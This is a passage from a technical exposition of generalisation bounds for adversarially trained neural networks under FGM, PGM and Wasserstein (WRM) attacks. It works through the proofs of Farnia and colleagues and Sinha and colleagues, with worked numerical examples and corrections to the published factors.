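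$$L=p_d\sum_{i=1}^dp_i=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|_2 .$$

The sum inside $G$ has the same form because noise in the early layers affects the later layers much as a small change to the input would. In the example network, every $p_i$ is 1, so $L=5$.

This value can be far above the actual rate of change. The gradient in the example has norm at most 1, so it can change by at most 2 between any two inputs, but $L$ times the attack radius is 12.2.

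Both calculations need activation functions whose slopes change gradually, so the proof excludes ReLU. The exclusion seems to come from the method of proof, since ReLU and ELU networks generalise about equally well in experiments. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with PGM training, Farnia and colleagues report a generalisation gap of 49 points with ReLU and 45 with ELU.

### The normalisation lemma

A small change in the gradient can cause a large change in the attack, because FGM keeps the gradient's direction but discards its length. For example, the gradients $(1,\,0)$ and $(1,\,0.002)$ are 0.002 apart and point in nearly the same direction, so they are still only about 0.005 apart after FGM rescales both to length 2.44. The gradients $(0.001,\,0)$ and $(-0.001,\,0)$ are also 0.002 apart, but they point in opposite directions, so rescaling turns them into $(2.44,\,0)$ and $(-2.44,\,0)$, which are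 4.88 apart.

The normalisation lemma turns this into an inequality. If the longer of two vectors $z$ and $z'$ has length at least $\kappa$, then

$$\left\|\varepsilon\frac{z}{\|z\|}-\varepsilon\frac{z'}{\|z'\|}\right\|\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,\|z-z'\| .$$

To prove it, let $z$ be the longer vector and write

$$\frac{z}{\|z\|}-\frac{z'}{\|z'\|}=\frac{z-z'}{\|z\|}+\frac{\|z'\|-\|z\|}{\|z\|}\cdot\frac{z'}{\|z'\|} .$$

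The lengths of two vectors differ by at most the distance between them, so each term on the right has length at most $\|z-z'\|/\|z\|$. Since $\|z\|\ge\kappa$, adding the two bounds and multiplying by $\varepsilon$ gives the result.

This is the step at which $\kappa$ enters the theory. Applied to the gradients of the trained and the noisy network, the lemma gives

$$\|\delta'-\delta\|_2\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,G ,$$

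which shrinks with the noise as the proof requires. With $\kappa=0$ the right-hand side is infinite.

The lemma requires only the longer vector to have length at least $\kappa$. This matters because Farnia and colleagues assume the lower bound for networks in a given class, and Gaussian noise can push the weights out of that class, where the bound may not hold. The trained network is in the class, so its gradient has length at least $\kappa$, which is enough to satisfy the lemma.

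This convenience introduces the factor 2. For the vectors $(\kappa,0)$ and $(-t,0)$, the ratio of the two distances approaches $2\varepsilon/\kappa$ as $t \to 0$, so no smaller constant works. If both gradients had length at least $\kappa$, the factor would be 1 in Euclidean length. Shortening both vectors to length $\kappa$ would then project them onto a ball of that radius, which never increases the distance between them.

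### The FGM theorem

Suppose that the relative noise in every layer is at most $\rho$. The weight part of the change in the output is then at most $e(B+\varepsilon)p_d\,d\rho$. Inserting $G$ into the normalisation lemma, with $\|x\|_2\le B$, gives

$$\text{attack part}\le\frac{2e^2\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,p_d\,d\rho\,\big(p_d+BL\big).$$

For inputs as long as images usually are, $p_d$ is negligible beside $BL$ (1 against 244 in the example), and the theorem drops it. Up to a constant, the two parts together are at most

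$$(B+\varepsilon)\,p_d\,d\rho\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon L}{\kappa}\right).$$

Without an attack, the limit was proportional to $B\,p_d\,d\rho$. The attack therefore reduces the noise that the proof can allow by the factor $1+\varepsilon L/\kappa$, besides the small change from $B$ to $B+\varepsilon$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is inversely proportional to the square of the noise level, so the factor enters the complexity term squared:

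$$\Phi^{\mathrm{fgm}}=\Phi\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon L}{\kappa}\right)^{2}.$$

The rest of the proof goes through as for unperturbed data, including the grid over the layers' norms. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every network in the class satisfies

$$L_0^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f_w)+\mathcal O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f_w)+d\ln\frac{dn\ln M}{\eta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

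The gradient can change by at most $\varepsilon L$ over a distance $\varepsilon$. The factor is close to 1 only when this change is small compared with the gradient's minimum norm, so that the loss is nearly linear across the ball. Then the attack direction is stable and the bound is about the same as for clean data.

For the example network with $\kappa=1$, the weight part is at most about $700\rho$ and the attack part at most about $27{,}000\rho$. Keeping the scores within 0.25 requires reducing the relative noise in each layer from about 0.0004 without an attack to about 0.000009 with one. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the possible movement of the attack.

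Xiao and colleagues restate the theorem for ReLU networks, to which the proof does not apply, and leave $1+\varepsilon L/\kappa$ unsquared under the root. Without the square, the attack would multiply the square-root term by only $\sqrt{1+\varepsilon L/\kappa}$. In the example, this factor would be 3.6 instead of 13.2 at $\kappa=1$, and 35 instead of 1,221 at $\kappa=0.01$. The original theorem has the square, and the derivation through the divergence confirms it.

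### What the theorem assumes

Several of the conditions are mild. The conditions on the input length $B$, the balance factor $M$ and the activation carry over from the bound without an attack, except that the activation's derivative must now also have Lipschitz constant 1.

The loss must meet the same two Lipschitz conditions as a function of the scores. Cross-entropy narrowly fails one of them. Its gradient with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the true class, and the gradient's length can be as large as $\sqrt2$. Dividing the loss by $\sqrt2$ fixes this. It also divides $\kappa$ by $\sqrt2$, but it leaves both attacks unchanged because they don't depend on the gradient's length.

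The attack has to be Euclidean, which excludes FGSM and the $\ell_\infty$ version of PGM. The normalisation lemma holds for any norm, but FGSM replaces each coordinate of the gradient by its sign instead of rescaling the gradient, and a lower bound on the gradient's length does not keep individual coordinates away from zero. For example, the gradients $(1,\,0.001)$ and $(1,\,-0.001)$ are both longer than 1 and almost identical, yet FGSM moves the second coordinate by $+\varepsilon$ for one and $-\varepsilon$ for the other. A version for FGSM would need a condition on every coordinate that affects the output. Farnia and colleagues ran $\ell_\infty$ attacks in their experiments, but their theorems do not cover these attacks.

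The lower bound is the demanding condition, because the same $\kappa$ must work for all networks, labels and points near the data. Measurements on the training images cannot establish this, since they cover one network and finitely many points. A later section discusses whether real networks satisfy the condition.

The proof does not use all of the condition. FGM takes the gradient only at the original image, so the lower bound is needed at surrounding points only for PGM, which visits them. The attack uses the true label, so other labels matter only if the data source can attach them to the same image. The single $\kappa$ for all networks could also be replaced by a grid of possible values, like the one over $\beta$. Each network could then use its own minimum gradient, which would add a small logarithmic term to the generalisation bound. That minimum would still have to be known over all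 possible inputs, including those outside the training set.

### PGM: the difference grows from step to step

PGM computes a new gradient at every step, so a small difference between the two perturbations changes the next pair of gradients and can grow from step to step. Let $D_k$ be the distance between the perturbations of the trained and the noisy network after $k$ steps, with $D_0=0$. At the next step, the difference in the networks' weights contributes at most $G$ to the difference between the gradients (now with $\|x\|_2$ replaced by $B+\varepsilon$), and the difference in the points the attacks have reached contributes at most $LD_k$. The two steps therefore differ by at most $(2\alpha/\kappa)(G+LD_k)$, by the normalisation lemma with step size $\alpha$.

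In their proof, Farnia and colleagues take this to be the whole of the new distance. With $s=2\alpha L/\kappa$ the recursion is

$$D_{k+1}\le\frac{2\alpha}{\kappa}G+sD_k ,$$

and summing it over $r$ steps gives

$$D_r\le\frac{2\alpha G}{\kappa}\big(1+s+\dots+s^{r-1}\big)=\frac{2\alpha G}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{s^r-1}{s-1} .$$

For FGM the corresponding limit was $2\varepsilon G/\kappa$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ by $\alpha(s^r-1)/(s-1)$ in the FGM factor therefore gives the factor in the published PGM theorem:

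$$1+\frac s2\cdot\frac{s^r-1}{s-1}.$$

When $s<1$, the geometric series converges, and the factor stays under $1+\frac{s}{2(1-s)}$ however many steps the attack takes. At $s=1$ the factor is $1+r/2$, and above 1 it grows exponentially with the number of steps. Farnia and colleagues highlight the favourable case, $L/\kappa<1/(2\alpha)$, in which they find that the PGM bound exceeds the FGM bound by a factor of at most $1/(1-s)$.

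The recursion leaves out a term, however. A PGM step adds a new vector to the perturbation that is already there, so the old distance $D_k$ carries over into the new one. The projection onto the ball does not remove it, because projection only guarantees that distances do not grow. The correct recursion is

$$D_{k+1}\le D_k+\frac{2\alpha}{\kappa}\big(G+LD_k\big)=(1+s)D_k+\frac{2\alpha}{\kappa}G .$$

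The omission matters, for example, when the loss has the same gradient at every input. Here $L$ can be zero, so the published limit on the distance is $2\alpha G/\kappa$ for any number of steps. But the two attacks move in straight lines in slightly different directions, so the distance between them grows in proportion to the number of steps while both are inside the ball. If the steps are small enough, both attacks stay inside the ball long enough for this distance to exceed the published limit.

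The error also shows when we set $\alpha=2\varepsilon/r$, as in the experiments, and increase the number of steps $r$. Then $s$ goes to zero and the published factor goes to 1, which would mean that an attack in many tiny steps does not increase the bound, although a single step of the full length gives a factor of $1+\varepsilon L/\kappa$.

Solving the corrected recursion in the same way replaces the published factor by

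$$1+\frac{(1+s)^r-1}{2} .$$

This factor grows exponentially in $r$ for every fixed positive $s$, so its behaviour does not change at $s=1$. If the steps get shorter as $r$ grows, so that $r\alpha=2\varepsilon$, the factor stays below $\tfrac12\big(1+e^{4\varepsilon L/\kappa}\big)$, so its size depends on the ratio $\varepsilon L/\kappa$. The table compares the two factors for 15 steps.

| $s$ | Published PGM factor | Factor with $D_k$ carried over |
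|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 219 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 16,400 |
| 3.25 | $3.5\times10^7$ | $1.3\times10^9$ |
| 325 | $2.4\times10^{37}$ | $2.5\times10^{37}$ |

The two factors agree closely when $s$ is large, so the correction hardly changes the conclusion for networks whose PGM bound was already enormous. It matters most below $s=1$, where the published formula implies protection against a growing number of steps. For any $s$, if there is more than one step, the proof supports the theorem only with the larger factor.

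The PGM theorem also has an extra $r$ inside the logarithm in $d\ln(rdn\ln M/\eta)$. The published factor contains $L^r$, so a small error in the spectral norms grows with the number of steps. To keep that error within a constant, the grid must approximate each norm to a relative accuracy of $1/(rd)$ instead of $1/d$. With five layers and 15 steps, this adds about 14 to the numerator, which is negligible compared with the other term.

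Both recursions describe a worst case in which the difference between the gradients always pushes the two attacks further apart. But near a maximum of the loss, gradients on either side point towards the maximum and can bring nearby attacks together. The proof cannot account for this because the Lipschitz bound limits only how fast the gradient changes.

### A ceiling on κ

A larger $\kappa$ makes both bounds smaller, but $\kappa$ cannot be arbitrarily large. In the chain-rule formula, the matrices stretch $q$ by at most the product of their spectral norms, the slopes do not lengthen it, and $q$ itself has length at most 1. The gradient is therefore never longer than $p_d$, and

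$$\kappa\le\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2 .$$

Dividing $L=p_d\sum_ip_i$ by the largest possible $\kappa$ shows that

$$1+\frac{\varepsilon L}{\kappa}\ge1+\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^dp_i .$$

The attack increases the bound even when the gradient is as long as it can be at every point. For the example network, the ceiling is $\kappa=1$, and the FGM factor is at least 13.2. The ratio $s$ is at least $2\alpha\sum_ip_i=3.25$, so the published PGM factor always grows exponentially for this network. With this step size, a five-layer network with equal spectral norms would have $s$ below 1 only if every norm were below about 0.63 and the gradient were at the ceiling everywhere.

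Because the theorem uses one $\kappa$ for the whole class, $\kappa$ can be at most the smallest product of spectral norms among the networks in the class. The balance condition with $M$ only limits how much the layers differ, so this product can still be arbitrarily close to zero. Stating the theorem for a class therefore requires excluding networks with very small weights.

A shared $\kappa$ also increases the FGM factor for networks with larger spectral norms. Suppose the class contains the example network and another with every spectral norm equal to 2. The second network has $L=32\times62=1{,}984$. Its FGM factor is at least 4,842 with the shared ceiling of 1 on $\kappa$, but could be as low as 152 if $\kappa$ could rise to the network's own ceiling of 32.

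The ceiling on $\kappa$ qualifies a claim in the introduction of Farnia and colleagues' paper, that the attack's contribution to the bound vanishes once spectral normalisation makes the norms small enough. If $\kappa$ stays fixed while the norms shrink, their product soon falls below $\kappa$ and the assumption fails, so the claim can hold only if $\kappa$ falls roughly in proportion to the product. Even with $\kappa$ at the ceiling, a five-layer network with $\varepsilon=2.44$ needs spectral norms of about 0.29 before the FGM factor drops to 2. Such a network shrinks the distance between any two images by a factor of about 500 or more, and its margins have to shrink accordingly.

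### The size of the factors for the example network

The table applies the theorems to the example network, with 15 PGM steps of size $\alpha=0.325$. The last column omits the constants, as in the earlier calculation for clean data.

| Attack | $\kappa$ | Added factor | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 192 |
| FGM | 1 | 13.2 | 2,700 |
| FGM | 0.01 | 1,221 | 250,000 |
| PGM, published factor | 1 | $3.5\times10^7$ | $7\times10^9$ |
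| PGM, with $D_k$ carried over | 1 | $1.3\times10^9$ | $2.7\times10^{11}$ |

The rows with $\kappa=1$ are the most favourable that the ceiling allows. The FGM term would fall below 1 only with about 360 billion training images. Farnia and colleagues' explicit constants would raise the 2,700 to about 14 million, partly because the attack part contains up to three spectral norms per layer and the grid introduces a small error into each.

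For PGM, the published inequality allows relative noise of about $3\times10^{-12}$ in each layer. Many networks store their weights as 32-bit numbers, which have relative rounding errors of up to $6\times10^{-8}$. So the proof cannot guarantee that a network and a copy with differently rounded weights behave alike under attack, though in practice their accuracy would probably be almost the same.

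For the example network, the published PGM term is about 2.6 million times the FGM term. Measured generalisation gaps differ far less between the two attacks. On AlexNet, Farnia and colleagues found a gap of 44 points after FGM training and 49 after PGM training, each measured under the attack used in training. AlexNet is a different network, but the ratio of 2.6 million comes from multiplying a worst-case factor 15 times and is not evidence that PGM training generalises millions of times worse.

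## Wasserstein attacks: a limit on how fast the gradient changes

The WRM bound replaces the lower bound $\kappa$ with the assumption that the penalty $\lambda$ exceeds $L$, the limit on how fast the gradient changes with the input. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) derived the attack from a problem about probability distributions, which explains its form and name.

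### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far mass must move to turn one probability distribution into another. The version written $\mathcal W_1$ is the smallest possible average distance moved. Suppose that one distribution has half its mass at 0 and half at 3 on a line, and another has half at 1 and half at 5. Moving the mass from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 5 gives an average distance of 1.5, while moving it from 0 to 5 and from 3 to 1 gives 3.5, so $\mathcal W_1$ is 1.5. WRM uses half the squared distance instead, which averages 1.25 and 7.25 for the same two plans.

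For distributions $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D'$ over inputs, the WRM version is

$$\mathcal W(\mathcal D',\mathcal D)=\min\ \mathbb E\big[\tfrac12\|X'-X\|_2^2\big],$$

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing an $X$ drawn from $\mathcal D$ with an $X'$ drawn from $\mathcal D'$. Changing a label costs infinitely much, so only the images can move.

Let $\hat{\mathcal D}$ be the training set, with equal mass on each example. An adversary with budget $b$ may pick any distribution $\mathcal D'$ with $\mathcal W(\mathcal D',\hat{\mathcal D})\le b$. The budget limits only the average cost, so the adversary can leave most images alone and move a few of them a long way. An attack that moves every image by at most $\varepsilon$ has an average cost of at most $\varepsilon^2/2$. The worst average loss within a budget of $b=\varepsilon^2/2$ is therefore at least as large as under perturbations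 of size at most $\varepsilon$.

### From distributions to single examples

The adversary's problem looks hard because it ranges over all distributions, and every image draws on the same budget. It becomes easy if the adversary pays a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost instead. Nothing then links the images, so the adversary can send each one to wherever the loss minus the price is highest:

$$\max_{\mathcal D'}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\mathcal D'}[\ell]-\lambda\,\mathcal W(\mathcal D',\hat{\mathcal D})\Big\}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\lambda(x_i,y_i),\qquad \ell_\lambda(x,y)=\max_\delta\Big[\ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)-\frac\lambda2\|\delta\|_2^2\Big].$$

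The maximisation inside $\ell_\lambda$ is the WRM attack.

The priced problem also answers the original one. For any $\mathcal D'$ within the budget, the equation above gives $\mathbb E_{\mathcal D'}[\ell]\le\lambda b+\frac1n\sum_i\ell_\lambda(x_i,y_i)$. This holds for every $\lambda\ge0$, so the best upper limit comes from the $\lambda$ that minimises the right-hand side. For continuous losses and costs, Sinha and colleagues show that this limit is exact:

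$$\max_{\mathcal W(\mathcal D',\hat{\mathcal D})\le b}\mathbb E_{\mathcal D'}[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda b+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\lambda(x_i,y_i)\Big\}.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ that corresponds to a given budget $b$ has a simple formula when the loss is linear around each image, with gradient $g_i$. WRM then moves the image by $g_i/\lambda$, and $\ell_\lambda$ exceeds the original loss by $\|g_i\|^2/(2\lambda)$. Let $g$ be the root-mean-square length of the gradients, and let $a=\sqrt{2b}$ be the budget expressed as a root-mean-square distance. The minimum over $\lambda$ is at $\lambda=g/a$, so a smaller budget corresponds to a larger penalty. At this minimum, the worst-case loss equals the mean loss plus $ag$.

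### Why the penalty has to exceed L

The slope of the attack's objective is $\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\delta$. Over a distance $t$ in any direction, the loss gradient can raise this slope by at most $Lt$, while the penalty lowers it by exactly $\lambda t$. If $\lambda>L$, the slope falls at a rate of at least $\lambda-L$, so the objective is concave and has one peak. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the peak is NP-hard for ReLU networks, which are not smooth, and recommend smooth activations such as ELU.

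A one-dimensional loss shows why the difference $\lambda-L$ matters. Let the loss near some input be $t\delta+\frac L2\delta^2$, so the gradient at the input is $t$ and it changes at rate $L$. The peak of the WRM objective is then at

$$\delta=\frac{t}{\lambda-L}.$$

Suppose $L=5$ and weight noise changes $t$ from 0.01 to −0.01. The attack moves from 0.002 to −0.002 at $\lambda=10$, and from 0.02 to −0.02 at $\lambda=5.5$. The FGM attack would jump from $+\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$. WRM becomes just as unstable once $\lambda$ falls below $L$, because the objective then curves upwards and the sign of $t$ determines the attack's direction.

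The gap between $\lambda$ and $L$ also determines how fast the attack converges to its peak. Gradient ascent with step size $1/\lambda$ replaces $\delta$ by $\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)/\lambda$, and each step multiplies the distance to the peak by at most $L/\lambda$. After 15 steps, at most 0.003% of the initial distance remains at $\lambda=10$, but up to 24% may remain at $\lambda=5.5$.

### The guarantee of Sinha and colleagues

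The duality formula describes the training set. To reach new data, Sinha and colleagues assume that the loss is bounded and prove that, with high probability, every network in the class and every budget satisfy

$$\max_{\mathcal W(\mathcal D',\mathcal D)\le b}\mathbb E_{\mathcal D'}[\ell]\le\lambda b+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\lambda(x_i,y_i)+\epsilon_n,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the source of the data and $\epsilon_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The size of $\epsilon_n$ depends on a covering number, which is the number of loss functions needed so that every loss in the class lies close to one of them.

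The attack does not increase the covering number, because if two losses differ by at most 0.01 at every input, their penalised maxima also differ by at most 0.01, wherever those maxima occur. This inequality requires neither a lower bound on the gradient nor $\lambda>L$, which matters only for computing $\ell_\lambda$.

For a network with $D$ weights, $\epsilon_n$ grows like $\sqrt{D/n}$, which is large when there are more weights than training images. Sinha and colleagues concede that the result may be too loose for security-critical use, and they leave $\epsilon_n$ out when they plot the bound against measured losses. They also propose applying the duality formula directly to a test set, which requires no $\epsilon_n$ but certifies the loss only on those test images.

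The guarantee concerns an average loss, and Farnia and colleagues object that it does not cover the error rate or the margin loss. For cross-entropy, however, it does imply a bound on the error rate. If the network misclassifies an input, it gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least $\ln2\approx0.69$. The worst-case error at radius $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most 1.44 times the worst-case loss with budget $\varepsilon^2/2$. This bound is informative only when that loss is below 0.69, and it does not involve a margin.

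Sinha and colleagues also prove that the attack's average transport cost on the training set is close to its average on new data. This result depends on where the peaks are as well as how high they are, so it does require $\lambda>L$. If the weights of two networks are a distance $t$ apart, their peaks are at most a constant times $t/(\lambda-L)$ apart. The margin bound relies on the same kind of stability.

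### The WRM margin bound

Farnia and colleagues measure the margin loss at the point $x+\delta$ that maximises the training loss. Two very different perturbations can give almost the same training loss but different predictions, so their proof has to bound how much $\delta$ itself changes when noise is added to the weights. As with FGM, the change in the output splits into a part due to the weights and a part due to the attack. The attack part is at most $p_d\|\delta'-\delta\|_2$, where $p_d$ is the product of the spectral norms and $\delta'$ is the perturbation for the noisy network.

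At each peak the slope is zero, so

$$\lambda\delta=\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x+\delta),y),\qquad \lambda\delta'=\nabla_x\ell(f_{w+u}(x+\delta'),y).$$

Subtract the two equations, and add and subtract the trained network's gradient at $x+\delta'$. One of the resulting differences compares two networks at the same input, and the quantity $G$ from the FGM proof limits it. The other compares two inputs to the same network, and it is at most $L\|\delta'-\delta\|_2$. Hence

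$$\lambda\|\delta'-\delta\|_2\le G+L\|\delta'-\delta\|_2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\|\delta'-\delta\|_2\le\frac{G}{\lambda-L}.$$

For FGM the limit was $2\varepsilon G/\kappa$. No step here divides by the length of a gradient, so $\kappa$ does not appear.

Because the gradient is never longer than $p_d$, the attack moves an input by at most $p_d/\lambda$, and $B+p_d/\lambda$ replaces $B+\varepsilon$ as the limit on the input's length. With relative noise of at most $\rho$ in each layer, the weight part and the attack part together are at most a constant times

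$$\Big(B+\frac{p_d}\lambda\Big)p_d\,d\rho\Big(1+\frac{L}{\lambda-L}\Big)=\Big(B+\frac{p_d}\lambda\Big)p_d\,d\rho\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-L}.$$

The factor enters the complexity term squared, as before:

$$\Phi^{\mathrm{wrm}}=\Phi\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-L}\right)^2.$$

The theorem assumes that every network in the class has $L\le(1-\tau)\lambda$ for some fixed $\tau$ between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every such network satisfies

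$$L_0^{\mathrm{wrm}}(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma^{\mathrm{wrm}}(f_w)+\mathcal O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\big(B+\frac{p_d}{\lambda}\big)^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi^{\mathrm{wrm}}(f_w)+d\ln\frac{dn\ln M}{\tau\eta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

The safety margin $\tau$ is needed because the grid only approximates the spectral norms, and the approximation could otherwise push $L$ past $\lambda$. Grid steps of relative size $\tau/(4d)$ keep the grid's value of $L$ below $(1-\tau/2)\lambda$. A small $\tau$ adds only $d\ln(1/\tau)$ to the numerator, which is about 12 for the example network at $\lambda=5.5$.

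### What the proof uses

The WRM theorem refers back to the assumptions of the FGM theorem, which include the lower bound $\kappa$, but its proof in the appendix never uses $\kappa$. The proof's lemma on the stability of the attack needs only the Lipschitz conditions on the activation, the loss and their derivatives, together with $L<\lambda$. The WRM theorem therefore holds without $\kappa$. This matters because Sinha and colleagues found that WRM training makes the gradients near the data smaller, which makes any lower bound on them harder to satisfy.

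The appendix contains two slips, and neither affects the theorem. Its intermediate lines omit one factor of $p_d$ from the attack part, but the final formula includes it, as the derivation above requires. The appendix also bounds both perturbations by $p_d/\lambda$, although the noisy network's spectral norms can be larger. Their product is at most $e$ times $p_d$, so correcting this changes only a constant.

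Weight noise might also push the noisy copy's $L$ above $\lambda$, so that its objective has several peaks. The proof allows for this because the loss grows at most linearly with distance while the penalty grows quadratically, so a highest point always exists and has zero slope. The only $L$ in the inequality is the trained network's.

The claim in Farnia and colleagues' main text that the WRM bound is at most $1/(\lambda-L)$ times the FGM bound is wrong as stated. As $\lambda$ grows, that product goes to zero, while the WRM bound approaches the bound for clean data.

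The derivation also covers an attack that stops before it reaches the peak. Let $D_k$ be the distance between the two networks' perturbations after $k$ ascent steps of size $1/\lambda$, starting from zero. Then $D_{k+1}\le(G+LD_k)/\lambda$, and summing the geometric series shows that $D_k$ stays below $G/(\lambda-L)$ for any number of steps. The same argument fails for PGM because a PGM step adds to the old perturbation, whereas a step of size $1/\lambda$ here replaces it.

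The WRM condition is also much easier to check than the FGM condition, because $L$ depends only on the spectral norms. Anyone with the weights can compute $L$ and compare it with $\lambda$.

### The size of the bound and of the attack

The example network has $L=5$ and $p_d=1$. The table gives its WRM factor for three penalties, and the FGM factor for an attack whose radius is the maximum distance WRM can move an input. The square-root terms omit constants, as in the earlier tables.

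| $\lambda$ | Largest WRM perturbation | WRM factor | Square-root term | FGM factor, $\kappa=1$ | FGM factor, $\kappa=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 200 | 1.05 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 390 | 1.5 | 51 |
| 5.5 | 0.18 | 11 | 2,100 | 1.9 | 92 |

The WRM factors look far better than the earlier FGM factor of 13.2, but that factor was for a radius of 2.44. The condition $\lambda>L$ keeps the WRM perturbation below

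$$\frac{p_d}{L}=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^dp_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the product of the first $i$ spectral norms. For the example network the limit is 0.2, or 0.4% of the length of a typical CIFAR-10 input. The theorem cannot cover an attack on this network that moves an input any further.

At equal radius, the comparison depends on $\kappa$. With $\kappa=1$, the maximum for this network, the FGM theorem gives the smaller factor. At $\lambda=10$ the factors are equal if $\kappa=0.5$, so FGM's is smaller only if the gradient is at least half its maximum length everywhere near the data. That is a strong requirement, and for small attacks the WRM theorem is more useful.

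The WRM condition is hard to meet for large attacks. A five-layer network with equal spectral norms would need every norm to be below about 0.29 to let WRM move an input by 2.44. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Farnia and colleagues set $\lambda$ to about 0.1, a fiftieth of the example network's $L$. The next section examines such violations. Sinha and colleagues describe WRM as a heuristic, like the other attacks, when the penalty is this small relative to $L$. In their MNIST experiments, WRM training matched or beat FGM and PGM training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones.

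### Bounds for the Wasserstein worst-case risk

A separate line of work bounds the worst average loss within a fixed budget, without reference to any particular attack. This is called distributionally robust optimisation, which means choosing a model by its performance on the worst distribution in a set.

Under the simpler guarantee, the worst-case loss around the true distribution exceeds the worst-case loss around the training set, with the same budget, by at most an error term. The argument for a single $\lambda$ nearly proves this. If the loss lies between 0 and $m$, the minimising $\lambda$ is at most $m/b$, because a larger $\lambda$ would make the term $\lambda b$ alone exceed $m$. On a bounded set of inputs, a grid of values up to $m/b$ then covers every relevant $\lambda$, and the grid's size affects the error term only through a logarithm. Apart from that logarithm, the error term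 shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, with no condition on the gradient. Sinha and colleagues report that Lee and Raginsky concurrently proved similar guarantees for the model that minimises the worst-case loss on the training set.

A more ambitious goal is an exact guarantee that the worst-case loss around the training set is at least the ordinary loss on new data, with no error term. The budget must then account for the sampling error. One way to ensure this is to make the budget so large that the true distribution lies within that distance of the training set. But for inputs with $k$ coordinates, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of size $n$ and its source generally shrinks only like $n^{-1/k}$. For CIFAR-10, with $k=3{,}072$ and $n=50{,}000$, this factor is 0.996, so the training images hardly reduce the required budget.

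A much smaller budget is enough to cover the sampling error if the loss has some slope. In the linear case, a root-mean-square budget of $a$ adds $ag$ to the mean training loss, where $g$ is the root-mean-square gradient. For a smooth loss, the same holds up to a term of order $a^2$. If the sampling error is at most $C/\sqrt n$ for every loss in the class, a budget slightly above $C/(g\sqrt n)$ covers it. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) and *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (An and Gao, 2021) developed this connection between robustness and the size of the gradient.

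This argument requires $g$ to stay above zero across the class. Because $g$ is an average over images, this requirement is far weaker than the one for FGM. For example, a loss whose gradient has length 1 at half the images and 0 at the rest has $\kappa=0$ but $g\approx 0.71$.

The requirement is also necessary at this radius. Suppose the loss is 0 on half of the true distribution and 1 on the other half, and an image must move a distance of at least 1 before its loss rises. The gradient is then zero at every image. With 50,000 training images, the training loss typically differs from the true value of 1/2 by about 0.2 percentage points, and it is too low about half the time. An adversary with radius $a=1/\sqrt n$ can move at most a share $a^2=1/n$ of the images that far, which raises the loss by at most 0.002 percentage points. The exact guarantee therefore fails for about half of all training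 sets.

A larger radius makes the gradient condition unnecessary. Suppose that the inputs are bounded, so that the transport cost between any two is at most $c$, and that every loss in the class has an average at least $q$ below its maximum. For simplicity, this argument leaves out labels. If the multiplier $\lambda$ is below $q/c$, the adversary can move every input to the point of highest loss, and the penalised loss is still at least the true average. If $\lambda$ is at least $q/c$, the term $\lambda b$ is at least $qb/c$, which exceeds the sampling error when $b$ is a large enough multiple of $1/\sqrt n$. The radius $a=\sqrt{2b}$ is then of order $n^{-1/4}$.

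| Condition on the losses | Order of the radius $a$ | Value for $n=50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, with an average gradient bounded away from zero | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.0045 |
| Average at least a fixed amount below the maximum | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.067 |
| None (the true distribution lies within the budget) | $n^{-1/k}$, here with $k=3{,}072$ | 0.996 |

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, prove exact guarantees for general classes of models. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, conclude that such guarantees hold without restrictive assumptions on the transport cost or the class of losses, and without confining the budget to a special range. They obtain this by working directly with the non-smoothness of the worst-case problem.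 Even so, the flat-loss example rules out any such guarantee at a root-mean-square radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ for losses that are flat at the data.

These results control the maximum value of the penalised loss, but the attack-specific error depends on where that maximum is reached, so none of them replaces the margin bound of Farnia and colleagues.

### Bounding the risk by the distance between sample and source

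Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, put no restriction on the classifier at all. They allow every measurable rule that assigns class probabilities to inputs, and they use the loss $1-f_y(x)$, where $f_y(x)$ is the probability given to the true class. The attacker pays a cost $c(x,x')$ for moving $x$ to $x'$. They compare the classifier that minimises the attacked loss on the training set with the best possible classifier, and bound the difference in their attacked losses on new data:

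$$0\le\text{excess risk}\le2\max(2,L_c)\,\mathcal W_1(\hat{\mathcal D},\mathcal D).$$

Here $\mathcal W_1$ charges for distance plus 1 for any change of label, and $L_c$ is a constant that depends on the cost.

The proof needs no smoothness from the classifier, because the attack supplies it. Define the attacked score

$$s(x,y)=\min_{x'}\big[f_y(x')+c(x,x')\big].$$

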